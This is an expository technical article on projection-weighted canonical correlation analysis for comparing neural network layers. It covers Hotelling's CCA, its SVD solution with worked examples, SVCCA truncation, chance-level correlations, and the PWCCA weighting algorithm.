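# Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis for comparing neural network layers

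## Comparing two layers, and canonical correlation analysis as defined in 1936

Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) measures how similar two neural network layers are by comparing their responses to the same inputs. The score runs from 0, when the responses have no linear relation, to 1, when they match up to a linear transformation. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) introduced it in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* as a weighted version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique from 1936. Researchers use the score to find out, for instance, whether two networks that learned the same task separately developed similar internal representations of their data.

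A neural network passes each input, such as an image, through a series of layers. A layer is a set of units called neurons, each of which produces one number per input, called its activation. The activations of a layer with p1 neurons on n inputs form a matrix X with n rows, one per input, and p1 columns, one per neuron. A second layer, from the same network or another, gives a matrix Y with n rows and p2 columns for the same inputs. Each matrix is its layer's representation of the inputs. The usual first step is to centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean from every entry in that column.

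Each row of X corresponds to the same row of Y because both belong to the same input, but the columns do not correspond. Two networks of identical design start training from different random weights, and nothing in the training procedure ties a particular role to a particular neuron, since swapping two neurons of a layer together with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 7 of one network to resemble neuron 7 of the other.

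Reordering the neurons does not solve this problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes two attempts at direct matching. Li and colleagues (2015) paired the neurons of two networks to maximize the sum of the correlations within pairs. Wang and colleagues (2018) looked for subsets of neurons that could reproduce each other through linear combinations, within some tolerance, and found only very small ones in intermediate layers. One-to-one pairing also leaves some neurons unmatched when the layers differ in width, as with layers of 64 and 512 neurons.

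Anyone who compares X with Y must therefore decide which differences to ignore. A score is invariant to a kind of change if making that change to a layer leaves the score the same. The mildest such change is a permutation, which only reorders the columns. Pasad (2025) remarks in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* that the order of the features should not affect the conclusions. An orthogonal map, loosely called a rotation, multiplies X by a square matrix U with U^T U = I. It mixes the neurons but preserves the distance between any two inputs. An invertible linear map multiplies X by any square matrix A that has an inverse, and it may stretch some directions and shrink others. Permutations are orthogonal maps, and orthogonal maps are invertible, so a score that is invariant to all invertible linear maps is also invariant to permutations and orthogonal maps.

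CCA has the widest of the three invariances, and the argument for it rests on how layers connect. The next layer typically multiplies X by a weight matrix W, adds constants and applies a nonlinear function. Replacing X with XA and W with A^(-1)W leaves the product XW unchanged, so the network's output stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues present this argument but reject its conclusion, and users of these scores have disagreed since 2019 about which invariance is right.

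### The iterative definition

*Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (Hotelling, 1936) studies two sets of measurements on the same cases, such as mental tests and physical measurements of the same people, the components of the wind at two places, or the prices and crops of several commodities. It examines the relations between the sets that do not change when the measurements within each set are re-expressed linearly. For example, one person may record the height to the shoulder and the distance from there to the top of the head, while another records the height to the shoulder and the full stature. Both records contain the same information, so a statement about how body measurements relate to anything else should not depend on which record the statistician has. Comparing two layers is the same problem, with inputs in place of people and neurons in place of measurements. Researchers first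 applied CCA to it in 2017.

A linear projection of a layer is a weighted sum of its neurons. With one weight per neuron, collected in a vector w, the projection Xw is a vector with one value per input. For centred vectors the correlation is the inner product divided by the two lengths:

corr(Xw, Yv) = (Xw)^T (Yv) / ( |Xw| |Yv| )

CCA first finds the weight vectors w and v that maximize this correlation. These vectors, w_1 and v_1, are the first canonical weights. The projections h_1 = Xw_1 and g_1 = Yv_1 are the first canonical variables, and their correlation, rho_1, is the first canonical correlation. Multiplying w or v by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so by convention each canonical variable is scaled to length 1. No canonical correlation is negative, because changing the sign of one weight vector turns a negative correlation into a positive one.

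The second step repeats the search, but the new projection of X must be uncorrelated with h_1, and the new projection of Y must be uncorrelated with g_1. Without this restriction, the search would return the first pair again. The i-th step finds the highest correlation between a projection Xw that is uncorrelated with h_1, ..., h_(i-1) and a projection Yv that is uncorrelated with g_1, ..., g_(i-1). A layer of p1 neurons has at most p1 nonzero, mutually uncorrelated projections, so the procedure ends after min(p1, p2) steps, the number of neurons in the narrower layer. The result is a list of correlations between 0 and 1, in descending order.

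The restriction applies only within each layer, but Hotelling proved that mismatched canonical variables from the two layers are also uncorrelated. For example, h_1 is uncorrelated with g_2, g_3 and all the later canonical variables of Y. The table of correlations between neurons of X and neurons of Y has p1 × p2 entries, which are generally all nonzero. The corresponding table for the canonical variables has the canonical correlations on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

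Hotelling's first numerical example shows that the procedure can isolate a relationship that comparing tests one pair at a time cannot. The psychologist Truman Kelley had given 140 seventh-grade pupils a speed test and a power test in both reading and arithmetic. The correlations between a reading test and an arithmetic test were all weak, the largest being 0.24 between the two speed tests, but the first canonical correlation was 0.3945. Its weights had opposite signs on speed and power in both subjects, so the two subjects were most strongly related through the contrast of speed with power. Pupils who were fast relative to their power in reading tended to be fast relative to their power in arithmetic.

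The second canonical correlation was 0.0688. Hotelling compared it with 0.0848, the standard error when the true correlation is zero, and found no evidence of a second common component. When two network layers are compared, a small positive rho_i may likewise result only from the method, which chooses weights to maximise the correlation in the available data and cannot return a negative number.

### Solving all the steps at once

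Taken literally, the definition involves a series of separate optimisations, each dependent on the ones before. Hotelling turned the conditions for a maximum into a determinantal equation with p1 + p2 rows, whose roots are the canonical correlations, their negatives and some zeros. For larger sets, his paper gives a method of repeated matrix multiplication that finds the largest correlation first and can then find the others in turn. Modern software whitens each layer, then takes one singular value decomposition. Morcos and colleagues present CCA this way.

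Let C_XX = X^T X, C_YY = Y^T Y and C_XY = X^T Y. Up to a common factor these are the covariances within X, within Y and between the two. The correlation to maximise is

corr(Xw, Yv) = w^T C_XY v / ( sqrt(w^T C_XX w) × sqrt(v^T C_YY v) )

The awkward part is the denominator. The length of Xw depends on how the neurons of X correlate with one another, so the restriction to projections of length 1 translates into a complicated restriction on w. A change of variables removes the difficulty. Write

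w = C_XX^(-1/2) s and v = C_YY^(-1/2) t

where C_XX^(-1/2) is the symmetric, positive definite matrix whose square is the inverse of C_XX. It exists as long as no neuron is an exact linear combination of the others. Now w^T C_XX w equals s^T s, which is the squared length of s, and the same happens for Y. The problem becomes

corr(Xw, Yv) = s^T M t / ( |s| |t| ), with M = C_XX^(-1/2) C_XY C_YY^(-1/2)

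This operation, called whitening, replaces the data matrix X with X C_XX^(-1/2), whose columns are uncorrelated and have length 1. It removes the correlations and differences of scale among neurons within each layer, so M contains only what relates one layer to the other.

The singular value decomposition is a standard factorisation that exists for every matrix. It writes M as S D T^T, where S has orthonormal columns s_1, s_2, ..., T has orthonormal columns t_1, t_2, ..., and D is diagonal, with entries d_1 ≥ d_2 ≥ ... ≥ 0 called singular values. To see that these solve the problem, take any s and t of length 1. Let alpha_i be the inner product of s with s_i, and beta_i the inner product of t with t_i. Then

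s^T M t = d_1 alpha_1 beta_1 + d_2 alpha_2 beta_2 + ...

The squares of the alpha_i add up to at most 1, and so do the squares of the beta_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the products alpha_i beta_i also add up to at most 1. No d_i exceeds d_1, so the whole expression is at most d_1, and it equals d_1 when s = s_1 and t = t_1. Therefore rho_1 = d_1, which completes the first step of the definition.

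In the second step, the new projection Xw must be uncorrelated with h_1. Their inner product is w^T C_XX w_1 = s^T s_1 = alpha_1, so the constraint is alpha_1 = 0, and likewise beta_1 = 0 on the Y side. This removes the first term of the sum, so the maximum is d_2, the largest remaining singular value, reached at s_2 and t_2. The same reasoning applies to every later step. One decomposition therefore gives all the canonical correlations, rho_i = d_i, and the canonical weights, w_i = C_XX^(-1/2) s_i and v_i = C_YY^(-1/2) t_i. Mismatched pairs are uncorrelated because h_i^T g_j equals s_i^T M t_j, an off-diagonal entry of D, which is zero.

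If two singular values are equal, more than one choice of singular vectors is possible, so the canonical variables are not unique, although the correlations are. In the extreme case where a layer is compared with itself, every rho_i is 1 and any set of uncorrelated projections of length 1 can serve as the canonical variables.

A second form of the solution is shorter and easier to reason with. The whitened matrix Q_X = X C_XX^(-1/2) has orthonormal columns that span the same space as the columns of X, which makes it an orthonormal basis of that space. With Q_Y defined likewise, M is simply Q_X^T Q_Y. Any other orthonormal bases would do as well. Suppose Q' is another orthonormal basis of the space that X spans. Then Q' = Q_X B for some square matrix B, and

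B^T B = B^T Q_X^T Q_X B = Q'^T Q' = I

so B is orthogonal, as Kornblith and colleagues show in an appendix. Using Q' in place of Q_X turns M into B^T M. That matrix has the decomposition (B^T S) D T^T, with the same D as before. Hence the compact statement:

rho_1, rho_2, ... are the singular values of Q_X^T Q_Y, for any orthonormal bases Q_X and Q_Y of the columns of X and of Y.

Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, turned this form into an algorithm to improve numerical accuracy. The older procedure starts by computing X^T X, which can permanently lose information in finite-precision arithmetic. Björck and Golub instead factor X directly as Q_X R_X, with R_X upper triangular, do the same for Y, and compute the singular value decomposition of Q_X^T Q_Y. The canonical weights are then w_i = R_X^(-1) s_i.

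Their analysis also shows that a small disturbance of X can shift the canonical correlations by an amount that grows with the condition number of X, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. A layer whose neurons nearly duplicate one another has a very large condition number, so tiny changes in its activations can noticeably alter the correlations. Pasad, who applies CCA to speech models, adds a small constant to the diagonals of the covariance matrices before inverting them, which keeps the inversion stable.

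### A worked example

Let a, b and c be three centred vectors of length 1, each uncorrelated with the other two. Think of them as three independent patterns of response over the n inputs. The first layer has two neurons, one for each of the first two patterns. The second layer has one neuron that follows a imperfectly, with an admixture of c, and one that follows b exactly:

X = (a, b)

Y = (0.8a + 0.6c, b)

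The columns of Y also have length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and they are uncorrelated. Both matrices are therefore orthonormal bases already, and whitening changes nothing. The product Q_X^T Q_Y consists of the four inner products between a neuron of X and a neuron of Y:

| | 0.8a + 0.6c | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |

Its singular values are 1 and 0.8. The iterative definition gives the same values. A unit-length projection of X has the form alpha a + beta b, with alpha² + beta² = 1. A unit-length projection of Y has the form gamma (0.8a + 0.6c) + delta b, with gamma² + delta² = 1. Their correlation is 0.8 alpha gamma + beta delta, which reaches its maximum of 1 at beta = delta = 1, so h_1 and g_1 are both b. In the second step, both projections must be orthogonal to b, which leaves only a for X and 0.8a + 0.6c for Y, with a correlation of 0.8.

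Now mix the neurons of the first layer. Suppose that a different training run had produced

X' = (a + b, a - b)

Every neuron now responds to both patterns. The neuron a + b has a correlation of 0.57 with the first neuron of Y and 0.71 with the second. For a - b, the correlations are 0.57 and -0.71. The best one-to-one matching between these neurons and those of Y has an average correlation of 0.64, down from 0.9 for the original X.

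The canonical correlations do not move. The columns of X' are uncorrelated and have length sqrt(2), so whitening divides each of them by sqrt(2). The new matrix Q_X'^T Q_Y is

| | 0.8a + 0.6c | b |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/sqrt(2) | 0.8/sqrt(2) | 1/sqrt(2) |
| (a - b)/sqrt(2) | 0.8/sqrt(2) | -1/sqrt(2) |

Multiplying this matrix by its own transpose gives a matrix with 0.82 on the diagonal and -0.18 off it. The eigenvalues of that product are 0.82 + 0.18 = 1 and 0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64. The singular values are their square roots, again 1 and 0.8.

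The first canonical variable is still b, which the mixed layer contains as half of (a + b) minus half of (a - b). The second is still a, which is half of (a + b) plus half of (a - b). Only the canonical weights have changed. For b, they were (0, 1) on the original neurons and are (1/2, -1/2) on the mixed ones.

The reason is easier to see geometrically. Each neuron is a vector in a space with one dimension per input, and a layer's projections fill a flat subspace through the origin. In the example, each layer fills a plane in the three-dimensional space of a, b and c, and the two planes meet along the line through b, like two pages of a half-open book along the spine. The angle between the planes along that line is zero, with cosine 1, and they open at an angle of about 37 degrees, with cosine 0.8.

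Hotelling pointed out that canonical correlations are always cosines of this kind, and that they completely describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The French mathematician Camille Jordan had published the idea of these angles in 1875, in *Essai sur la géométrie à n dimensions*, without reference to statistics. Mixing the neurons of X replaces its two arrows with two others in the same plane, so the angle between the planes stays the same.

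### Why invertible maps change nothing

The step from the example to the general claim is short. Let A be any invertible matrix with p1 rows and columns, and replace X by XA. For every weight vector w,

Xw = (XA)(A^(-1) w)

so every projection of the old layer is also a projection of the new one, with weights A^(-1)w. In the other direction, (XA)w = X(Aw), so the new layer has no projections that the old one lacked. The two layers offer exactly the same set of candidate vectors. Each step of the definition looks for the highest correlation among the candidates, under restrictions that concern only how candidates correlate with earlier choices. Neither the correlations nor the restrictions refer to the weights behind a vector. The search therefore runs over the same set, under the same rules, and finds the same maxima. An invertible matrix applied to Y makes no difference for the same reason.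 Adding a constant to a neuron's activations makes none either, because centring removes it.

The argument holds only if the transformation is invertible. If only the sum a + b is kept from the first layer, no weights can recover a or b separately, and the plane becomes a line. The two canonical correlations, 1 and 0.8, are then replaced by one, the cosine of the angle between that line and the plane of Y, which is sqrt(0.82), or about 0.91. The argument also does not cover nonlinear changes. Squaring each activation of X, for example, would generally make the columns span a different subspace, which could change the correlations.

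Hotelling also proved the converse, that any quantity that depends on the covariances and is unchanged by invertible maps is a function of the canonical correlations rho_i alone. Transforming each layer with its own canonical weights reduces the covariances to the standard pattern of zeros, ones and canonical correlations. This transformation leaves the quantity unchanged, and afterwards only the rho_i can vary. A designer who wants full invariance can therefore choose only how to combine the rho_i. PWCCA weights the rho_i by amounts that depend on the neurons themselves, so it cannot have the full invariance of the correlations it averages.

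### From a list of correlations to one score

Two layers of 512 neurons yield 512 canonical correlations, but most comparisons require a single number. Hotelling proposed the vector correlation, which for layers of equal width is the product of all the rho_i. It suits sets of two or three measurements. For wide layers the product is too small to be useful, since a hundred correlations of 0.95 multiply to less than 0.01, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The largest correlation alone can overstate similarity. In the worked example it is 1, although the layers differ on a.

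Research on neural networks has mostly used averages. With p = min(p1, p2), the two plain ones are

mean CCA = (rho_1 + rho_2 + ... + rho_p) / p

mean squared CCA = (rho_1² + rho_2² + ... + rho_p²) / p

For the worked example they are 0.9 and 0.82. The second is never larger than the first, because no rho_i exceeds 1. Both are symmetric, because exchanging X and Y transposes the matrix Q_X^T Q_Y, which does not change its singular values.

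The mean squared version needs no singular value decomposition, because the squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries. In the mixed example the squared entries of Q_X'^T Q_Y are 0.32, 0.5, 0.32 and 0.5. These add up to 1.64, and half of that is 0.82. The mean squared version also measures how well one layer predicts the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that if we whiten the narrower layer, X, and fit each of its columns by least squares from the neurons of Y, the share of variance explained is exactly the mean squared canonical correlation. In the example Y predicts b perfectly and accounts for 64 per cent of the variance of a, which averages to 82 per cent. Long before anyone applied the quantity to networks, statisticians knew it as Yanai's GCD measure, and several statistical packages report the sum without the division by p as Pillai's trace.

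The plain mean can't be interpreted as explained variance as simply as the mean square can, but Raghu and colleagues adopted it in 2017, and PWCCA builds on it. The choice between the two averages can affect a comparison. Suppose one pair of layers has canonical correlations 1 and 0, and another has 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 0.5 for both pairs, but the mean square is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The mean square therefore favours layers that share a few directions exactly over layers that share many loosely.

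Because both averages divide by the smaller width, a layer whose only neuron is a scores 1 against a layer of a hundred neurons that includes a. The narrow layer's activity can be recovered entirely from the wide one, but the score doesn't reflect the 99 dimensions of the wide layer that have no counterpart in the narrow one.

A further limitation follows from the invariance. If we shrink the second neuron of the worked example to a hundredth of its size, so that X = (a, 0.01b), the pattern b supplies about one part in ten thousand of the layer's variance, and a supplies the rest. Whitening scales b back up to length 1 before the comparison, so the canonical correlations are still 1 and 0.8. Their mean is still 0.9, and half of its weight is on a direction in which the layer hardly varies.

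## Canonical correlations between network layers in 2017, and two sources of spurious similarity

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) were the first to apply CCA to deep networks, in *SVCCA*. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, removes such faint directions before the comparison. Neuroscientists had already used CCA to compare simulated with measured brain activity, and computational linguists had used it on word vectors from several languages.

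Raghu and colleagues adopt the geometric view of CCA, in which a layer is the subspace spanned by its neurons' response vectors. Each vector contains one neuron's responses to a fixed set of inputs. Listing a neuron's responses to every possible input would be impossible, and they were more interested in responses to natural images than to random data. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) credit Raghu and colleagues with the next-layer argument for invariance to invertible linear maps.

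SVCCA begins with a singular value decomposition of each centred layer, X = U S V^T. The columns u_1, u_2, ... of U are uncorrelated, unit-length patterns of response over the n inputs, and each neuron's response is a weighted sum of them. The singular values sigma_1 ≥ sigma_2 ≥ ... on the diagonal of S measure how strongly the layer follows each pattern, and the layer's variance along u_i is proportional to sigma_i². SVCCA keeps only enough leading patterns to account for a set share of the variance, usually 99 per cent. The score is the mean CCA of the two reduced layers.

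In the example, SVCCA therefore drops b from X = (a, 0.01b). It keeps both dimensions of the second layer, Y = (0.8a + 0.6c, b), because the two neurons have equal variance. This leaves one canonical correlation, so the SVCCA score is 0.8, compared with 0.9 for mean CCA.

Like CCA, SVCCA detects only linear relations. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) therefore did not use it for networks whose representations may be strongly curved. They instead measured how well an input's neighbours in one layer predict its neighbours in the other.

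### Layers settle from the bottom up

In the main experiment, Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, and a residual network adds connections that skip over layers. At several points during training, they compared every layer with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final form first and later layers followed, except for the very top layers. They report the same order for recurrent networks, which process sequences, in an appendix.

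This suggested saving computation by no longer updating the lower layers once they have finished learning. In "freeze training", each layer of the convolutional network stops learning after a fraction of the training time equal to its position divided by the number of layers. The residual network freezes whole blocks of layers on the same schedule. Over ten runs, freeze training reduced computation and improved accuracy on new images. The code repository for this work and its 2018 successor, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), describes these experiments as preliminary and leaves other architectures and learning rates as open questions.

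Raghu and colleagues also used the canonical directions to test how much of a layer a network needs. They compared two separately trained networks, ranked the directions by how well they matched, and projected the output of a 512-neuron layer onto the best few. With 25 directions and no retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512. Subspaces built from randomly chosen neurons, or from the most active ones, needed many more dimensions to reach the same accuracy. Most of the 512 canonical correlations therefore describe directions that the task barely uses, and mean CCA would count them all equally.

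Researchers use "spurious correlation" for two different problems with averaged canonical correlations. With few inputs, CCA finds high correlations even between unrelated layers. The average also gives directions that account for little of a layer's activity as much weight as dominant ones. More inputs reduce the first problem, but the second would remain even with infinitely many.

### Too few inputs

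Suppose that X and Y are independent of each other and that each has Gaussian rows, drawn independently for each input. Every true canonical correlation is then zero. Correlations between neurons within a layer do not matter, because canonical correlations do not change under invertible maps, and such a map can turn the neurons into uncorrelated ones of equal variance (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024, *Canonical Correlation Analysis*).

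Take p1 ≤ p2 ≤ n - 1. Centring makes each column add up to zero, which confines all the columns to a space of n - 1 dimensions. Let q be one column of Q_X, the orthonormal basis of X. Since the inputs are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, q is equally likely to point in any direction of that space. Now choose perpendicular axes such that the first p2 of them span the subspace of Y. The squared coordinates of q add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same expected value, 1/(n - 1). The part of q that lies in Y's subspace has a squared length equal to the sum of the first p2 squared coordinates, so the expected value is p2/(n - 1). Averaging this squared length over the p1 columns of Q_X gives the mean squared canonical correlation. Therefore

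expected value of (rho_1² + ... + rho_p1²) / p1 = p2 / (n - 1)

Only the wider layer's width appears in the result. The only property of Y that the argument uses is its dimension, so only one of the two layers needs to be Gaussian noise. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the formula implies that the expected mean CCA of unrelated layers is at most sqrt(p2/(n - 1)).

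With even fewer inputs, some correlations equal exactly 1. Two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space must share at least a line. Similarly, subspaces of p1 and p2 dimensions within a space of n - 1 dimensions must share at least p1 + p2 - (n - 1) dimensions when that number is positive, and each shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of 1. Two unrelated layers of 512 neurons therefore have 512 + 512 - 999 = 25 perfect correlations on 1,000 inputs. On 513 inputs, all 512 correlations are perfect because each layer spans the whole 512-dimensional space.

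The largest correlations matter too, since a researcher may read a high rho_1 as proof of a shared feature. If n, p1 and p2 are all large, the correlations of unrelated Gaussian layers fill a fixed interval, with upper end

rho_max = sqrt( (p1/n)(1 - p2/n) ) + sqrt( (p2/n)(1 - p1/n) )

For layers of equal width, with c = p/n, the formula simplifies to rho_max² = 4c(1 - c). At ten inputs per neuron, c is 0.1 and rho_max² is 0.36, so correlations of up to about 0.6 occur even when the layers are unrelated. Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulated 100 and 150 unrelated variables with 500 samples, for which the general formula gives an upper end of 0.86. They warn users of CCA that correlations well above zero don't imply that two data sets depend on each other.

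Their review also gives the whole limiting distribution of the squared correlations. Averaging rho over it for equal widths gives an expected mean CCA of

(sin t - t cos t) / (pi × c), where cos t = 1 - 2c

The chance levels for two unrelated layers of equal width are then:

| Inputs per neuron | Mean squared CCA | Mean CCA | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
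| 10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

A tutorial in the code repository provides a check on these formulas. For layers of 100 and 50 neurons of pure Gaussian noise on 2,000 inputs, it reports a mean CCA of 0.2074. The formula gives a ceiling of sqrt(100/1,999), or 0.224, and the mean should fall somewhat below this because the individual correlations vary, from roughly 0.07 to 0.37. As a baseline for comparing trained networks, the tutorial also compares two noise layers of 500 neurons on 10,000 inputs and reports 0.191, which matches the equal-width formula.

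The tutorial recommends five to ten times as many inputs as neurons, so a layer of 4,096 neurons needs between about 20,000 and 41,000 inputs. Some chance similarity remains even then. In the table, unrelated layers average 0.39 at five inputs per neuron and 0.27 at ten. Halving the chance level takes about four times as many inputs, because mean CCA between unrelated layers falls roughly with the inverse square root of the number of inputs. The tutorial also advises computing the score for random data of the same size and comparing the real score with it, which is therefore at least as useful. Later work formalized this by correcting scores against a null distribution.

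Small samples also hide weak relations. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*, simulated sets of 500 and 1,000 variables with 5,000 samples, for which chance alone produces squared correlations of up to 0.5. They included four true relations with squared correlations of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.16. In the sample, the three stronger ones appeared at about 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54, all too high. The fourth appeared at about 0.50, the same as the largest correlation expected by chance. Bao and colleagues prove that true correlations below a certain threshold do not rise above this chance maximum in the sample. For layers of equal width the threshold is rho² = c/(1 - c), where c is the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs. At ten inputs per neuron, a true correlation rho of less than about 0.33 therefore does not stand out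 from noise.

Morcos and colleagues describe how statistician Maurice Bartlett's significance test could set a cutoff. For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it checks whether the correlations after the k-th are larger than chance would produce. Once they are not, the average includes only the first k correlations. The researchers did not use the test because repeating it takes a lot of computation. It would also address only the sampling problem, since a pattern that makes up a tiny part of a layer's activity can still correlate significantly with something in the other layer.

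The number of inputs for a convolutional layer depends on how its positions are treated. The layer produces a grid of values for each of its filters, for example 16 × 16 positions for each of 64 filters. When Raghu and colleagues compare a layer with the same layer at another time or in another training run, they treat each position as a separate input. On 10,000 images, this gives 64 neurons and 2,560,000 rows. Different layers have no matching positions, so to compare them they treat each position of each filter as a separate neuron, which gives 16,384 neurons and 10,000 rows. With more neurons than rows, applying CCA directly to that matrix would give correlations that all equal 1.

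The large row count in the first arrangement overstates the amount of independent data, because the formulas assume independent rows but neighbouring positions in an image respond alike. For the second arrangement, Raghu and colleagues apply a discrete Fourier transform to each filter's grid. If the dataset includes every shifted copy of each image, with edges wrapping around, values at different frequencies become uncorrelated, and the problem splits into one small problem per frequency, each with 64 neurons. They introduced this step to save computation, but it also raises the ratio of inputs to neurons.

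Chance similarity can't easily explain the bottom-up pattern. A layer's width and the number of inputs stay the same throughout training, so the chance level of plain CCA would too. In SVCCA, the chance level can drift because the number of directions that pass the threshold may change as the network learns.

### Low-variance directions

Suppose two trained networks share 50 strong patterns in a layer of 200 neurons, and the remaining 150 dimensions of each layer contain faint noise unrelated between the two. Even with unlimited inputs, the canonical correlations are 50 ones and 150 zeros, and mean CCA is 0.25. The plain mean underestimates similarity here because it treats all directions as equally important, and Morcos and colleagues consider this error typical. The plain mean can also overestimate similarity, as it did for X = (a, 0.01b).

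Truncation handles the case of the two 200-neuron layers well. If the 150 noise dimensions together account for less than the 1 per cent of variance that SVCCA discards, 50 directions remain in each layer and the score rises to 1. If the extra 150 dimensions were strong but different in the two networks, SVCCA would keep them and the score would stay at 0.25. Mean CCA without truncation gives 0.25 in both cases.

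Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with three subspaces. A has 50 dimensions, and B and C each have 200, 50 of which coincide with A. The other 150 dimensions are noise in B and useful signal in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, although the 50 shared directions represent B well and C poorly. The decomposition reduces B to 50 dimensions but does not do the same to C. SVCCA still gives both pairs a score of 1, because it averages over the smaller number of directions, which is 50 both times.

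Removing directions also reduces the sampling problem. Going from 500 to 20 dimensions in both layers, with 10,000 inputs, lowers the mean correlation expected by chance from about 0.19 to about 0.04. A truncated score may therefore look more trustworthy because of which directions were removed or because fewer remain. To find out which reason matters, a user has to compute a random baseline with the same number of retained directions. Projection weights, the remedy proposed in 2018, do not change the number of dimensions.

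Truncation requires choosing a threshold, and even the customary 99 per cent can be read in two ways. In their main text, Raghu and colleagues refer to variance, which is proportional to the squares of the singular values, but in their appendix they add up the singular values themselves. Let the first layer be X = (a, eb), where e is the size of the second neuron. The singular values are 1 and e. A rule based on their sum drops b when 1/(1 + e) is at least 0.99, that is, for e up to 0.0101. A rule based on squares drops it for e up to 0.1005. At e = 0.05 only the rule based on squares drops b, so the same pair of layers scores 0.9 under the sum rule and 0.8 under the squares rule.

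Either rule also makes the score jump at the threshold. Under the sum rule, b is left out of the average at e = 0.0101 but has half the weight at e = 0.0102, so the score moves from 0.8 to 0.9 although the layer has hardly changed. Above the threshold, b has the same weight as a whether its size is 0.02 or 1, so the averaging problem remains among the directions that are kept.

Rescaling one neuron is an invertible map, so the jump also shows that SVCCA loses part of CCA's invariance by truncating. Kornblith and colleagues note that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible map only if the retained subspace stays the same. In the 2017 experiments, the SVCCA score between a batch normalisation layer and the layer before it was slightly below 1, even though batch normalisation only shifts and rescales each neuron, which cannot alter a canonical correlation. Raghu and colleagues attribute the gap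 to the rescaling, which changes the directions that make up the top 99 per cent of the variance.

Finally, truncation relies on the assumption that faint directions do not matter to the network. The 25-direction result supports this for one kind of network and task, but a faint pattern can still matter if the next layer multiplies it by a large weight. The tutorial calls the assumption a heuristic and suggests that it may fail for neurons with saturating activation functions, whose output levels off when their input is strong. If a useful pattern falls below the threshold, truncation removes it from the comparison, and later steps cannot recover it.

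## Projection weighting in 2018: the algorithm and what it corrects

Truncation either keeps a direction in full or discards it. Morcos and colleagues instead kept every direction and weighted the average, so that directions accounting for little of a layer's activity contribute little to the result. They got the idea from observing how layers change during training.

### Directions that settle and directions that keep changing

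Morcos and colleagues followed a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and recurrent networks trained to predict the next word in two text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. At several points in training, they used CCA to compare a layer's current state with its state at the end. In every case, performance reached its final level while many of the canonical correlations were still changing. Because the networks performed well before the corresponding directions reached their final form, Morcos and colleagues suggest that these directions are noise.

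In a second experiment, they compared an early state of a layer with its state halfway through training. They took the 100 directions with the highest correlations and the 100 with the lowest, then measured how well each group matched the layer at other times. The high-correlation group stayed stable, while the low-correlation group quickly became uncorrelated with the layer. Part of this contrast comes from the selection, because directions were grouped by how well they agreed with the halfway state. The second half of training is more informative, because the directions that had settled early could have disappeared then but did not.

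Finished networks come without a training history, so a practical method needs a criterion it can compute from activations alone. Morcos and colleagues weighted each direction by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for, hypothesising that directions that account for more are likely to matter more to the representation. The training experiments do not establish this, since a direction could settle early in training and still account for little of the activity. NIPS (2018) accepted the paper and published its reviews. One reviewer was "thoroughly convinced" of the method's usefulness but noted that the paper does not explore how stability, importance and generalisation are related.

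The alternative was Bartlett's significance test for the number of correlations to average. For a candidate number k, with p again the smaller of the two widths, the test statistic is

T_k = -( n - k - (p1 + p2 + 1)/2 + 1/rho_1² + ... + 1/rho_k² ) × log( (1 - rho_(k+1)²) × ... × (1 - rho_p²) )

If only the first k relations are real, T_k approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (p1 - k)(p2 - k) degrees of freedom. A much larger value is evidence of at least one more relation. Morcos and colleagues set the test aside because of the computation it requires, which is a weak objection because T_k needs only the rho_i that CCA has already produced. A stronger objection is that the test does not deal with faint directions.

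### The algorithm

Projection weighting takes the following steps, here with X supplying the weights:

1. Centre every column of X and Y.
2. Run CCA, which gives the canonical correlations rho_1, ..., rho_p and the canonical weights w_1, ..., w_p for X.
3. Form the canonical variables h_i = Xw_i.
4. Orthonormalise them by the Gram–Schmidt procedure: subtract from each h_i its components along the earlier ones, then rescale it to length 1.
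5. For each h_i, add up the absolute inner products with the neurons x_1, ..., x_p1, which are the columns of X. This gives the projection weight a_i = |h_i^T x_1| + ... + |h_i^T x_p1|.
6. Divide each a_i by the sum of them all, so that the normalised weights alpha_i add up to 1.
7. Average the canonical correlations with these weights:

PWCCA = alpha_1 rho_1 + alpha_2 rho_2 + ... + alpha_p rho_p

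Morcos and colleagues report the distance 1 - PWCCA, which is 0 for a perfect match. Computing the weights from the neurons of Y instead of X generally gives a different score.

In exact arithmetic the fourth step would change nothing, because canonical variables are already uncorrelated and of length 1. Morcos and colleagues include it because small numerical errors accumulate when a computer runs CCA. The step does not help when CCA itself fails. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) describes such failures on small batches of inputs, mostly when layer width is close to the number of inputs. Results varied from batch to batch, and sometimes the singular value decomposition did not converge or the output was not a number. The study therefore left both PWCCA and SVCCA out of several comparisons.

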